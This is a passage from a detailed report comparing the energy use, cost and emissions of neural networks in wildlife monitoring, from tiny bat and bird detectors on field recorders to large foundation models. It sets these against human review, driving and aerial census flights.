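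PolyChirp, the team's method, trains a classifier for the birds of one place. The network in the table had an average F2 score above 0.94 for up to ten species around Paris. F2 is like F1 but penalizes missed calls more than false alarms. The labels came from BirdNET, and the team used only those with a score of at least 0.92. The result shows how well a tiny network can copy BirdNET on clear calls, but doesn't establish that it identifies birds correctly in the wild.

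### Fifty-four million inferences

Bat recorders must sample sound several hundred thousand times a second and can fill more than 27 gigabytes a night, mostly with recordings that contain no bats. *BAD* (Ciapponi, Martinez Balvanera and colleagues, 2026) describes a CNN that checks a tenth of a second at a time and keeps only the clips with bat calls. In a test on 10,000 clips from places absent from its training data, about 5% of which contained bats, the CNN kept 65.3% of the bat clips and 0.6% of the others. A set of Goertzel filters, a simple method that checks the energy at chosen pitches, kept 36.1% of the bat clips and 19.7% of the others. Precision, the share of saved clips that contained bats, was 85.7% for the CNN and 9.0% for the filters. This is a large gain, but the "33×" improvement in precision that the paper reports is actually the ratio of the false-alarm rates (19.7% to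 0.6%).

Each inference uses 0.648 millijoules, and Ciapponi and colleagues calculate that a battery of 3 amp-hours could power more than 54 million of them. This sounds like years of monitoring. But each inference takes 0.03 seconds, during which the chip draws 6.55 milliamps, so the same battery lasts:

3,000 mAh ÷ 6.55 mA = 458 hours, or about 19 days of continuous running

Even in those 19 days, the chip could not process 54 million clips, because it spends another 0.074 seconds computing the spectrogram before each inference. The 0.648 millijoules don't include that step. If the chip draws the same current for it, each clip takes 2.2 millijoules and the battery lasts for about 16 million clips. Processing three seconds of sound then takes 67 millijoules, close to the 77 that WrenNet uses on an AudioMoth. The bat detector's figure looked more than a hundred times smaller because it covered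 a much shorter clip and only the inference.

The battery must also power the microphone and the memory card. An AudioMoth draws 9.2 milliamps just to take in sound. Adding this to the 6.55 milliamps would shorten the battery life from 19 days to 8, but the 9.2 milliamps already include the current drawn by a running processor, so the true battery life is probably between 8 and 19 days. Saving a clip takes about 18 milliamps for a second or two. Andrew Hill (2024), of Open Acoustic Devices, which makes the AudioMoth, notes that this current depends on the type of memory card and that rechargeable cells may deliver only 70–80% of their rated capacity. The lower capacity alone would reduce the 19 days to between 13 and 15.

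Bats fly at night, so the recorder could extend its battery life by running for ten hours and sleeping for fourteen. At 6.55 milliamps, ten hours use 65.5 milliamp-hours. If the sleeping device draws 0.1 milliamps, the other fourteen hours add only 1.4 milliamp-hours, and the battery lasts about 45 nights.

### Waking only when something happens

A device can save more by sleeping until a simpler circuit detects a sound. Suppose that this circuit draws 1 milliamp all the time and wakes the bat detector for 5% of it:

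1 mA + (0.05 × 6.55 mA) ≈ 1.33 mA

The battery would then last 94 days instead of 19. If the circuit never woke the detector, the battery would last 125 days, a limit set by the parts that have to stay on. Once the detector is mostly asleep, making its network smaller hardly extends battery life. The simple circuit also has to detect calls reliably, because the network never processes a call that the circuit misses.

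*Terracorder* (2024) simulates this trade-off. The device wakes from time to time, listens for a tenth of a second, and checks for an event with a Goertzel filter. When it checked every three seconds, it detected every event and lasted 0.69 years on a large battery. When its schedule adapted to earlier detections, it lasted 1.07 years but missed about 15% of events.

Today's AudioMoths gain much less, because the part that listens also uses most of the energy. Zabidi and colleagues project battery life when running DrongoNet from measurements that Benhamadi and colleagues made on AudioMoths with a 2.6 amp-hour battery.

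| What the recorder does | Battery life (hours) |
|---|---|
| Saves everything | 210 |
| Saves what a Goertzel filter picks out | 210 |
| Saves what a CNN picks out | 216 |
| Saves what a set of simple filters on the sound wave picks out | 241 |
| Saves what DrongoNet-Micro picks out, with birds in a tenth of clips (projected) | 201 |
| Runs a CNN but never saves anything (calculated) | 227 |

The recorder draws 11.45 milliamps while it listens and runs a CNN, compared with an average of 12.39 when it saves everything. Even if the CNN never saved a clip, the battery would therefore last only 8% longer. At its most sensitive setting, DrongoNet shortens battery life because it saves about a quarter of all clips. A stricter setting raises the projected battery life to between 209 and 216 hours, depending on how common birds are, but misses 6% of the clips with birds.

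Zabidi and colleagues see storage as the main benefit, since DrongoNet would make a 32-gigabyte card last 45 days instead of 28 with the Goertzel filter. But at the sampling rate they assume, the card could hold 278 hours of continuous sound, and the battery runs out after 210 hours, so the extra space is useful only with a larger battery or a solar panel. For an ordinary AudioMoth, this evidence supports Stowell's advice to record on a fixed schedule and analyse the sound later. Doing so also keeps clips that the recorder would otherwise discard, so that someone can run a better model on them in ten years' time.

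### Cameras for insects

The heat sensor that triggers an ordinary camera trap uses less than 1 milliwatt, but it rarely responds to insects, which have no detectable body heat. A camera for insects must therefore either take pictures all the time or use a program that detects insects in its images.

Gardiner, Rowlands and Simmons (2024), in *Towards Scalable Insect Monitoring*, trained eight small versions of MobileNetV2 to do this, keeping only 10% or 35% of the usual filters and reducing the images to as little as 96 by 96 pixels. On a £20 board with a built-in camera, the networks checked between two and eight pictures a second and drew less than 300 milliwatts. Gardiner and colleagues compare this with insect cameras that other teams have used in the field, assuming a 110 watt-hour battery for each.

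| Computer | Power (watts) | Battery life (days) |
|---|---|---|
| ESP32-S3 microcontroller with a small CNN | 0.125–0.3 | 15–37 |
| Raspberry Pi Zero W, recording video without AI | 0.62–1.13 | 4–7 |
| OpenMV H7+ microcontroller | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Nvidia Jetson Nano | 5–8 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 12.5 | 0.4 |

The comparison somewhat favours the small CNN, because its power was measured in a bench test that did not include saving full-size photographs, and because it reports only whether an insect is present, while most of the other AI systems also locate it. It is also less reliable in unfamiliar places. On test images similar to those used in training, the networks' AUC was between 0.92 and 0.97. On pictures from two field projects that were not used in training, it was 0.82 to 0.87 for the first project and only 0.59 to 0.69 for the second. With the second project's camera, the trigger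 would miss many insects or save many empty pictures.

Removing colour saved only 144 of the more than 94,000 parameters in the smallest networks, and the black-and-white versions were generally less accurate.

### Two kinds of small computer

Most of the devices in this section are microcontrollers, which combine a simple processor and a little memory on one chip. Vuilliomenet and colleagues compare microcontrollers with the Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer with its own operating system.

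| | Microcontroller | Single-board computer |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | AudioMoth, ESP32 | Raspberry Pi, Nvidia Jetson |
| Memory | Typically around 100 kilobytes | Gigabytes |
| Power | Usually milliwatts | Up to several watts |
| Price | About £50 for an AudioMoth | £40 to more than £200 |
| Time in the field on batteries | Up to a year | Days or weeks |
| Typical task | One species, or one kind of event | Many species at once |

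The prices overlap, so the choice depends mainly on how many species a project needs to identify and how long the device must run unattended. The battery lives above show that a microcontroller lasts a year only if it sleeps most of the time. Sending raw sound or pictures by radio takes much more energy than analysing them on the device. It therefore makes sense for a sensor that must report a chainsaw or an elephant within minutes to run a network itself and send only the result, even though a network would not extend the battery life of a recorder that stores its data.

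Few projects publish the figures needed for more exact estimates. Vuilliomenet and colleagues found that only half of the 82 studies reported energy use, 40% reported inference time, and 16% reported model size.

### Energy as time in the field

A recorder running around the clock produces 28,800 three-second clips a day. At 2.79 joules per clip, BirdNET on a Raspberry Pi would use 22 watt-hours a day for the calculations alone. Drawing that much electricity from the British grid emits about 3 grams of CO2 equivalent, which is hardly worth reducing. But three AA cells hold only about 9 watt-hours and would be empty in less than ten hours. WrenNet on an AudioMoth uses 0.077 joules per clip, so the same cells would power its calculations for two weeks.

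A smaller network is therefore valuable in the field because someone has to walk, drive or fly to the sensor whenever its battery runs out, and the sensor records nothing until they arrive. Emissions are a separate concern and can favour the opposite choice. At a field station with mains power, choosing WrenNet or BirdNET barely affects how the survey runs, so the more accurate network is better. On a remote ridge, a project might accept a network that confuses some thrushes if that meant monthly visits instead of weekly ones. With a solar panel, according to *Terracorder*, how well the device withstands the conditions limits its life, and power use no longer does.

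## The cost of making, adapting and running large pretrained models

Some of the small networks that run on field recorders were trained using a larger one. WrenNet was trained partly on BirdNET's scores, and PolyChirp's labels came from BirdNET. BirdNET is tiny compared with the models that technology companies now train, some of which conservationists also use. A large pretrained model that people adapt to many different tasks is called a foundation model. Making one can take millions of hours on expensive processors, but it can then be adapted in 22 minutes on a single graphics card.

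### From a bird classifier to a chatbot

Perch 2.0 is Google DeepMind's counterpart to BirdNET. Its core is a CNN with 12 million parameters that converts five seconds of sound into 1,536 numbers (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025, *Perch 2.0*). A final layer turns these into scores for 14,795 labels. That layer needs 1,536 × 14,795 weights, or about 23 million, which is almost twice as many parameters as the core has.

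Among the image models, MegaDetector v6 finds animals but doesn't name their species. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a transformer from Meta, trained on unlabelled pictures, that summarises any image as a list of numbers. Other developers can use these numbers to build classifiers. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained to match 214 million pictures of organisms with their names.

NatureLM-audio is more like a chatbot, in that users can ask it questions about a recording in ordinary words. *NatureLM-audio* (2024) reports that the model can identify some species absent from its training data. According to *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026), the model joins a sound encoder to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

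The makers of general chatbots publish much less. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* estimated the energy used to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but this estimate came from outside the company. Google has published the energy used by a typical Gemini prompt, but not the model's size or the cost of training it.

In the table, a dash marks a figure that the makers do not appear to have published.

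| Model | Parameters | Final training run | Training energy (MWh) | Energy per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BirdNET 2.4 | about 12 million (estimated from its file) | – | – | 2.8 J per 3-second clip on a Raspberry Pi (measured) |
| Perch 2.0 | 12 million, plus the final layer | 20–30 hours on one four-chip machine | 0.02–0.04 (estimated) | – |
| MegaDetector v6, compact | 22 million | – | – | about 160 J per image, with a large classifier (estimated) |
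| BioCLIP 2 | about 430 million | 32 H100 cards for 10 days | 6 (estimated) | – |
| DINOv3, largest version | 7 billion | 61,440 H100 card-hours | 47 (estimated) | – |
| NatureLM-audio | over 8 billion | 1.46 million H100 card-hours for Llama alone | 1,100 for Llama alone (estimated) | – |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 10,000 V100 cards for 15 days | 1,287 (estimated) | – |
| Gemini in 2025 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | 860 J per median text prompt (measured by Google) |

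Only two of the energy figures come from measurements. The estimate for Perch is based on an assumed 300 watts per chip. The estimates for BioCLIP 2, DINOv3 and Llama are the card-hours multiplied by an H100's rated 700 watts and a PUE of 1.1, which is how Meta's researchers calculated theirs. Estimates from rated power can be quite inaccurate, but these are good enough for comparing models whose energy use differs by factors of ten or a hundred.

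The figure for MegaDetector is calculated from a running time. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, ran a larger variant of MegaDetector with a species classifier built on DINOv3. Together they processed 19 images a minute on eight processor threads, without a graphics card. If the computer drew 50 watts, each image took about 160 joules. At that rate, a million images would take 37 days and 44 kWh.

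### Hundreds of runs behind one model

The table counts only the final training run for each model, which can be a very small part of the computing. To choose the settings for Perch 2.0, van Merriënboer and colleagues trained 100 models, then trained another 100 with settings a program picked from the results. These 200 runs took between 4,000 and 6,000 hours, or 5 to 7 MWh at the same assumed power. The team ran this search with each of two ways of selecting training clips, and again for a second phase of training, so the total was probably several times higher.

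Meta's researchers estimate that the whole DINOv3 project took roughly 9 million card-hours and emitted roughly 2,600 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The largest model's training run took 61,440 card-hours and emitted 18 tonnes, less than 1% of either total. Some of the rest went into other useful products, including smaller models and a version for satellite images. For the model's predecessor, *DINOv2* (2023) gives a project total of about 200,000 card-days (4.8 million card-hours), over 200 times the 22,000 card-hours of a single pretraining run.

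The final runs caused 15% of Olmo 3's emissions, so the total was about seven times what those runs emitted. Judging by Perch and the two DINO projects, this multiple can exceed a hundred, even for a bird classifier. A published training footprint therefore means little unless readers are told whether it includes the experiments. Dividing the total among users raises the allocation problems described earlier.

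A bigger model isn't always better for animal sounds. Van Merriënboer and colleagues also tried training without labels, the approach used for the DINO models, and it did not consistently beat training on species names. They conclude that "simple, supervised models are difficult to beat".

### How steeply computation rises with accuracy

Gascoyne and Lomas support their claim that deep learning is computationally expensive by citing Neil Thompson and colleagues. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), Thompson and colleagues argued that each gain in accuracy costs far more than the one before. In theory, cutting a network's error by a factor of k takes at least k² times as many training examples. Modern networks have more parameters than examples, so the number of parameters must grow by k² as well. Each example then passes through a network k² times as large:

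computation ∝ k² × k² = k⁴

Halving the error would therefore take at least 16 times the computation. Among networks that researchers had actually tested on ImageNet, computation had grown at about the ninth power, so halving the error takes 2⁹, or 512, times the computation. The team projected that training a network to an error of 5% on ImageNet, which the trend suggested would happen in 2025, would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

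That projection was more of a warning than a forecast. Its target of 5% error was also odd, because about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's usual test set are wrong, as Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021. Even a perfect network would therefore score an error of about 6%.

The ninth power also mostly describes the computation needed to set records. Matching an accuracy that someone has already achieved takes less computation over time. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), estimated that better methods halve the computation needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a range of four to 25 months. If the central estimate held for five years, the same accuracy would take a hundredth of the computation, before counting any improvement in chips. The fall in BirdNET's operations per clip is a small example.

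Thompson and colleagues expected rising costs either to slow progress or to push researchers towards more efficient methods. Methods did become more efficient, but companies also kept paying for larger models, especially language models, and those became far more capable. The argument is right that frontier models are expensive, but it has little bearing on a bird survey, which rarely needs one.

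### Reusing a model without changing it

Adapting a foundation model takes the least computation when all its weights stay unchanged. A researcher runs Perch 2.0 once over a set of recordings and saves the 1,536 numbers it produces for each clip. To recognise a new sound, the researcher labels a few examples and trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Each new sound needs only 1,537 weights, including a constant, which a laptop can find in seconds. Van Merriënboer and colleagues, who developed Perch 2.0, tested this method with just 16 examples of each sound.

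The saved numbers also take up much less space than the recordings. The Gothenburg survey would divide into 7.7 million five-second clips, and at four bytes per number, the saved numbers would take up about 47 gigabytes, compared with 7 terabytes for the sound. Any later analysis of the same recordings could start from the smaller file.

The method works on animals that were nearly absent from Perch's training data. In *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks*, Burns, Harrell and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers for whales and other underwater sounds on a few labelled examples. Perch's training recordings contained almost no marine mammals, but its features still beat those of most other models, including one made for whales. *ChiroEcho* (2026) uses Perch's weights as the starting point for a new bat classifier, although Perch's makers had removed all bat recordings from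 its training set.

Developers can also transfer the benefits of a giant model to a smaller one. Meta's researchers distilled the satellite version of DINOv3, which has 7 billion parameters, into a model with about 300 million. When estimating the height of forest canopies in places left out of training, both models had an average error of 3.2 metres. On one set of American forest plots, the smaller model did slightly better, with an error of 2.4 metres compared with 2.6 for the larger one. A project that maps forests would gain little from running the giant version.

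### A classifier for British wildlife

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) gives the fullest account of the cost of adapting a pretrained model for conservation. Fergus started from DeepFaune, a free camera-trap classifier that a consortium of more than 50 French partners had built on DINOv2. DeepFaune uses one label for all squirrels, which is no use in Britain, where the law protects the native red squirrel and lists the grey as an invasive species. DeepFaune also has no label for the curlew or for muntjac deer.

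Fergus replaced DeepFaune's last layer with a new one for 28 British classes. He first trained only this layer, for five epochs. He then also trained the last four of the network's 24 main blocks, at a hundredth of the original learning rate, so that training on the small data set would not erase what the network had already learned. He stopped once the score on a separate set of images had not improved for ten epochs. He did all of this on one Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card. As in SpeciesNet, the classifier received only crops around the animals, which MegaDetector v6 had found.

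The test used 20,212 photographs from MammalWeb, a British project in which volunteers run camera traps. Fergus found that 1,039 of the original test images were also in his training archive, and he removed every sequence that contained one. He then scored each model twice, first requiring the exact species and then accepting any label as precise as DeepFaune's own.

| Model | Exact species | At DeepFaune's level of detail |
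|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2, built on DINOv2 | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.3, built on DINOv3 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0, built on DINOv3 | 56.5% | 91.4% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% |

Fine-tuning gave the model British names but didn't make it better at recognising animals. When "squirrel" counts as a correct answer, the French model is slightly ahead, though its lead over v1.3 could be due to which volunteers' cameras happened to be in the test.

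Fergus then repeated the training with fewer images, three times for each number of images. The next table gives the averages. Accuracy is measured at DeepFaune's level of detail, and emissions are calculated with his British factor of 0.207 kg per kWh.

| Starting model | Training crops | Accuracy | Minutes | Memory (GB) | Energy (kWh) | CO2 equivalent (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 4,270 | 88.7% | 22 | 3.8 | 0.064 | 13 |
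| DINOv2 | 10,681 | 88.8% | 21 | 3.8 | 0.071 | 15 |
| DINOv2 | 21,360 | 88.2% | 31 | 3.8 | 0.122 | 25 |
| DINOv2 | 42,719 | 87.9% | 44 | 3.8 | 0.192 | 40 |
| DINOv3 | 4,270 | 90.1% | 46 | 4.4 | 0.114 | 24 |
| DINOv3 | 42,719 | 90.3% | 91 | 4.4 | 0.394 | 82 |

Using ten times as much data with DINOv2 made no detectable difference to accuracy on other people's cameras. Switching to the newer starting model added 1.5 points with the small set and 2.4 with the large one (calculated before rounding). The most likely reason is that pretraining had already taught the network to tell animals apart, and the British images mainly taught it which names to use.

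Cutting the data by nine-tenths cut energy use by only two-thirds, because the smaller sets needed more epochs and every epoch included the same check on the separate images. All 18 runs used 2.9 kWh and emitted about 0.6 kg. These figures cover only the graphics card, and Fergus took them from nvidia-smi, which underreported energy by about 12% when Kocher and colleagues tested it on runs of similar size. Even if the whole computer used twice as much energy as the card, one run would emit less than 200 grams. Meta's pretraining run for DINOv3 used about 120,000 times as much energy as the most energy-intensive run in the table.

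Every run also used a separate set of 5,410 labelled crops to decide when to stop training, more than the 4,270 in the smallest training set. A team with only 4,270 labelled crops in total would have to hold some back for this purpose, and might get worse results. Fergus didn't test anything below 10%, so nobody knows where accuracy starts to fall.

The gain from the newer model is also uncertain. On the 1,850 images from volunteers with no known link to the training archive, DINOv3 and DINOv2 were equally accurate. The two versions of DeepFaune also differ in image size and perhaps in training data, so the gain on the main set may not come entirely from DINOv3.

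Some errors would matter in practice. Both British versions reported an animal in 30% of the empty pictures, compared with 7% for SpeciesNet. Only three test images showed a red squirrel, and both versions labelled all three as grey, although they had separated the species almost perfectly on images from their own sites. A trap for grey squirrels that relied on this model could harm the red squirrels it was meant to protect. Fergus recommends testing with local images before any device acts on the labels.

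An earlier model from the same group indicates how much training time was saved by starting from DeepFaune. In *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026) started from general-purpose weights and trained a single network to find and name British animals in one step. Training took just over eight hours on eight RTX A6000 cards, or 65 card-hours, nearly 90 times as much as a full DeepFaune-UK run. However, this network also had to learn to find animals, which MegaDetector did for DeepFaune-UK.

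*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* tested both designs on 31,131 wildlife images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The two-step system with the DINOv3-based classifier named the species correctly in 90% of images, while the best one-step network, trained on the same regional data, did so in 56%. The two-step system takes more computation per image, but the one-step networks found no animal in about a quarter of the images.

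### What a question to a chatbot uses

In August 2025 Google estimated, from measurements in its own data centres, that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. This includes the data centre's overheads and the energy used by idle machines kept ready for busy periods. Two months earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining how he got the figure. Both figures are for models that newer ones have since replaced. Neither covers an agent that works on a task for hours, which may need as much computation as thousands of ordinary prompts.

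At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, a conservation officer who sends 20 prompts on each of 250 working days uses 1.2 kWh a year. Generating that much electricity on the recent British grid emits about 160 grams of carbon dioxide.

If each of the Gothenburg survey's 12.8 million clips were sent to a chatbot as one prompt of 0.24 watt-hours, the total would be 3.1 MWh and about 400 kg of CO2 equivalent. BirdNET could analyse them on a Raspberry Pi with 10 kWh, about 300 times less energy. The prompt figure is for a median text prompt, not a sound clip, so the real ratio could be well above or below 300. Still, using a general chatbot for a repetitive task is wasteful when a small model exists for it. It would make more sense to have the chatbot write the program that runs BirdNET.

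NatureLM-audio falls between the two. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text or sound. NatureLM-audio has 8 billion parameters, so it needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, about 20 times what BirdNET needs for a whole clip, and a single question and answer takes many tokens. In *Empowering our Critters* (2025), Borkar, Malviya and Sachdev proposed measuring the model's energy use on a Jetson, the kind of small computer that Nishikawa tested for wind farms. They calculated that the language model would fit in 6 gigabytes of memory if each weight took four bits. The proposal contains no results, so the amount of energy NatureLM-audio uses to answer a question about a recording is still unknown.

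### A £13,800 card and a $2,750 computer

Energy is a small part of the cost of fine-tuning, since 0.4 kWh of electricity costs pennies. Gascoyne and Lomas's complaint about access is strongest for hardware, which is much more expensive. The graphics card in their example, an Nvidia A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, costs £13,800, which few field projects could afford.

But few projects would have to buy such a card, because they could rent one. The team that used the card trained each model for ten epochs. The longest time per epoch that Gascoyne and Lomas found in the bioacoustics literature was two and a half hours, and at that rate ten epochs would take 25 hours. If a cloud company charged $3 an hour for the card, the run would cost $75, far less than the purchase price. Renting needs a payment card and a good internet connection, though, and some projects have neither.

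The same assumed rent shows where the real barrier is:

| Job | Card-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning DeepFaune-UK on 4,270 crops | 0.4 | about $1 |
| Final run of BioCLIP 2 | 7,680 | $23,000 |
| Final run of DINOv3 | 61,440 | $184,000 |
| Whole DINOv3 project | 9 million | $27 million |

Anyone who can rent a graphics card can do the first of these, and a research grant could cover the second. Only a large company or a government is likely to pay for the last.

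*GreenCrossingAI* (Boscoe, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example for a group that wants its own machine. Students at Southern Oregon University monitor animals where the state plans to build a wildlife bridge over the Interstate 5 motorway. Since 2021, their 20 to 35 cameras have produced about a million photos and videos, totalling 6.7 terabytes. The students used to click through every one, although 96% contain no animal.

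In 2024 the group bought a gaming computer for $2,750 (a little over £2,100 at the time), less than a sixth of the price of the A100 alone. Its graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory, about six times what Fergus's training runs needed, so it could probably fine-tune a classifier as well as run one. The students copy each memory card to the computer and run MegaDetector, which takes about 20 minutes per camera. They then identify the animals themselves. They can finish about ten memory cards in a six-hour day, including the labelling.

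Boscoe and colleagues checked MegaDetector on 10,000 images that people had already labelled, and were still exploring how best to use it when they wrote. They don't report running it on the whole collection. Birch and Morris give a rate of 250,000 images a day for a cheap gaming card. At that rate, a million images would take four days.

The group had several reasons to avoid the cloud. It had only a few thousand dollars, and it did not want to depend for years on the free Microsoft service that had processed its earlier images. Leaked photographs of endangered animals can also help poachers. The professors wanted students to take part in the analysis instead of just pressing a button. Uploading was also a burden, and for many projects it would be reason enough to avoid the cloud. Sending 6.7 terabytes over a field station's connection of 10 megabits a second would take two months.

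They also fitted a power meter to the graphics card and hope to run the computer on the university's solar panels, but the paper gives no energy figure. If the computer drew 600 watts for four days, processing the million files would have taken about 58 kWh. A meter reading would have been more useful than this rough estimate, since so few conservation projects report how much energy their analysis uses.

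Even $2,750 is a lot for many organisations, particularly in countries with the most threatened wildlife. They can run these models without a graphics card, but more slowly. At 19 images a minute, a computer can process about 27,000 a day, which is plenty for a few dozen cameras and similar to the 30,000 that Birch and Morris give for SpeciesNet on a laptop.

### Open weights and who controls them

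Fergus could adapt DeepFaune for about the price of a cup of tea because its developers had published its weights. He calls this a conditional kind of democratisation, in which small teams can take part in developing AI but can't produce the foundation models their work depends on. The largest gain he found on the main test set came from a model that Meta had trained at a cost no conservation group could afford.

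Licences are a concrete example of this dependence. DINOv2's permissive licence allows almost any use, but Meta wrote its own licence for DINOv3, and it forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derived model to pass on the same terms. DeepFaune's licence forbids adding restrictions to models derived from it. Fergus points out that the DINOv3 and DeepFaune licences are not obviously compatible, so it is unclear whether anyone can share a model built on both without breaching one of them. The question applies to his own DeepFaune-UK v1.3 and to the latest DeepFaune, and a small charity is unlikely to have a lawyer who can settle it.

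The dependence is fairly mild, because a company that changes the terms of its next model can't easily take back one that thousands of people have already downloaded. If Meta stopped publishing weights, Fergus could keep using DINOv2 or DINOv3. His evidence suggests that using a model one generation behind lowers accuracy by about two points, or perhaps not at all.

Hosted services carry a greater risk. Fergus's group ran one called Conservation AI, which at its peak processed about four million camera-trap images a week for free. It closed to the public in 2025, and its users had to find an alternative. The group now offers a program that organisations run on their own computers, and five organisations in Britain and Kenya use it. This means photographs of people and rare animals can stay in the country where they were taken.

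A Hopfield network would remove the dependence on Meta's weights, since anyone can write such a network in an afternoon. That is an advantage for a project that needs to detect two or three distinctive calls, but it doesn't help a team that has to tell 28 British species apart in blurred night-time photographs. Without Meta's weights, that team would have to either train a worse model at greater expense or go back to sorting pictures by hand.

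Conservation organisations could also pay for shared models. BioCLIP 2's final training run used an eighth as many card-hours as DINOv3's, an amount a research consortium could afford. Making a model that works on ordinary field data is harder. Fergus cites a study of 546 camera traps in which BioCLIP 2 and similar models did poorly at many sites until someone adapted them. A consortium would need labelled images from many regions, and money to keep retraining and supporting the model for years after its first release.

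## Computing costs beside fieldwork and human review

Without a neural network, a project might have people listen to all of its recordings or to a sample, or it might never have put up the recorders. Economists call what would otherwise have happened the counterfactual. How large the emissions from computing look depends on which counterfactual we choose and on how much the rest of the project emits.

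### One recorder for one year

A recorder that runs around the clock produces about 10.5 million three-second clips a year. Ciapponi and colleagues measured 2.79 joules per clip for BirdNET on a Raspberry Pi, so:

10.5 million × 2.79 J ≈ 29.3 million J ≈ 8.1 kWh

This emits 1.7 kg of CO2 equivalent at the older British factor of 0.207 kg per kWh, and 1.1 kg at the recent factor of 0.13. NESO's *Britain's Energy Explained* (2026) gives a similar average for June 2026, 0.132 kg per kWh. The UK Government attributes about 19 points of the latest 26% cut in the factor to a cleaner grid and the rest to changes in method.

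The 8.1 kWh figure is for a Pi that works through saved recordings without a break for 119 days and is then turned off. A Pi that analyses sound live has to stay on all year. The next table is again based on a draw of 2 watts while the Pi waits. The last row is an upper limit, calculated as if the Pi always drew the 2.84 watts it needs to run BirdNET.

| What the Pi does for a year | kWh | kg at 0.207 | kg at 0.13 |
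|---|---|---|---|
| WrenNet, calculations only | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| BirdNET, calculations only | 8.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| WrenNet live, with idle power | 17.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| BirdNET live, with idle power | 19.9 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Full power all year | 24.9 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

Idle power more than doubles BirdNET's total and multiplies WrenNet's by 35.

These emissions are for grid electricity, which a recorder in a forest doesn't have. Supplying the 8.1 kWh to run BirdNET for a year would take about 2,700 disposable AA cells, and by Chen and colleagues' figure, making them would produce 290 kg of emissions. That would be impractical, but it shows that the power source can matter far more than the choice of network. WrenNet on an AudioMoth would need about 75 cells for its calculations, and making those would produce 8 kg of emissions.

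### Listening instead

Lomas and colleagues took about ten hours to label 1,064 minutes of lemur sound. At that pace, a year of continuous sound from one recorder would take a person 4,900 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. A laptop that drew 30 watts during those hours would use 148 kWh, 18 times as much as BirdNET.

It would be a mistake to count the listener's meals, heating and commute as emissions from the survey. The listener would eat and heat a home anyway, and might well use the laptop for other work. The model mainly saves three years of the listener's time.

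But hardly any manager would pay for those three years of review, so the more likely alternative is a smaller survey. In 100 hours, a person could label about 177 hours of sound, and their laptop would use 3 kWh. BirdNET would use 8.1 kWh, about 5 kWh more, and cover about 50 times as much sound. If the alternative is no survey at all, the whole 8.1 kWh is extra. In both cases, using the model adds emissions but gives the project more information about birds.

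The model doesn't entirely replace the expert. In Gothenburg an ornithologist still listened for about 83 hours, and those hours should be counted in the model's total. Experts are still needed for written records too. *Environmental groups embrace AI, even as they warn of data center impacts* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that the Jane Goodall Institute expected to spend 13 to 15 years digitising its handwritten notes on chimpanzees, which are in the Kiha language and a scientific shorthand. A tool developed with Amazon can now process notes in minutes, but the institute still expects the project to take about two years.

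### Driving and flying

Durham University lists emissions of 0.1645 kg per kilometre for an average petrol car. At that rate, a 6.4-kilometre return trip to a site just over 3 kilometres away emits 1.1 kg, as much as a year of BirdNET's calculations. If the Pi ran at full power all year, the equivalent trip would be to a site 10 kilometres away. A loaded four-wheel drive on a dirt track would emit as much over a shorter distance.

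With the older electricity factor, the year's calculations produced the same emissions as 10 kilometres of driving. That distance has been shrinking because the British grid has become cleaner, while the government's 2026 update lists no major change for petrol cars.

Aircraft emit far more, and conservationists use them often. Geldard's *Counting to Conserve* describes ten days of counting for a national wildlife census in Kenya, when two pilots and two observers flew a Cessna 206 for about seven hours a day and covered some 4,200 square kilometres. The Sheldrick Wildlife Trust gave 25 drums of aviation fuel to a week-long census of the Tsavo area in February 2025, according to its *Aerial Unit Report* (2025). A later national census took 1,518 flight hours, according to IFAW, an animal welfare charity that supported it.

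None of the three gives emissions, so the next table assumes 50 litres of fuel per flight hour, 200 litres per drum and 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide per litre. For the passenger flight, it assumes 0.15 kg of carbon dioxide per kilometre for an economy seat. Official emission factors for flying vary with seat class and with whether they include the extra warming from emissions at altitude.

| Activity | Emissions (kg) | Equivalent recorder-years of BirdNET |
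|---|---|---|
| Driving 100 km | 16 | 16 |
| One return flight from London to Nairobi | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Geldard's ten days of counting | 8,000 | 7,600 |
| 25 drums of aviation fuel | 11,500 | 11,000 |
| 1,518 hours of census flights | 175,000 | 165,000 |

Flying one researcher from London to Kenya and back would emit more than running BirdNET on 900 recorders for a year, even if the flight's emissions were only half the figure in the table.

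However, computing can affect how much travel a project needs. Replacing batteries at a site 50 kilometres away emits 16 kg per visit. If a lighter network makes the batteries last long enough to skip one visit, this saves about fifteen times what BirdNET's calculations emit in a year.

### The elephants of Tsavo

According to Volcovici, nine people spent nine months reviewing about 200,000 images from a 2025 aerial survey of Kenya's largest protected area. Models trained on gaming graphics cards can now complete similar analyses in hours. Frank Pope, who runs Save the Elephants, a research charity in Kenya, said that human surveys had been missing about a third of the elephants, half of the zebras and giraffes, and three-quarters of the oryx.

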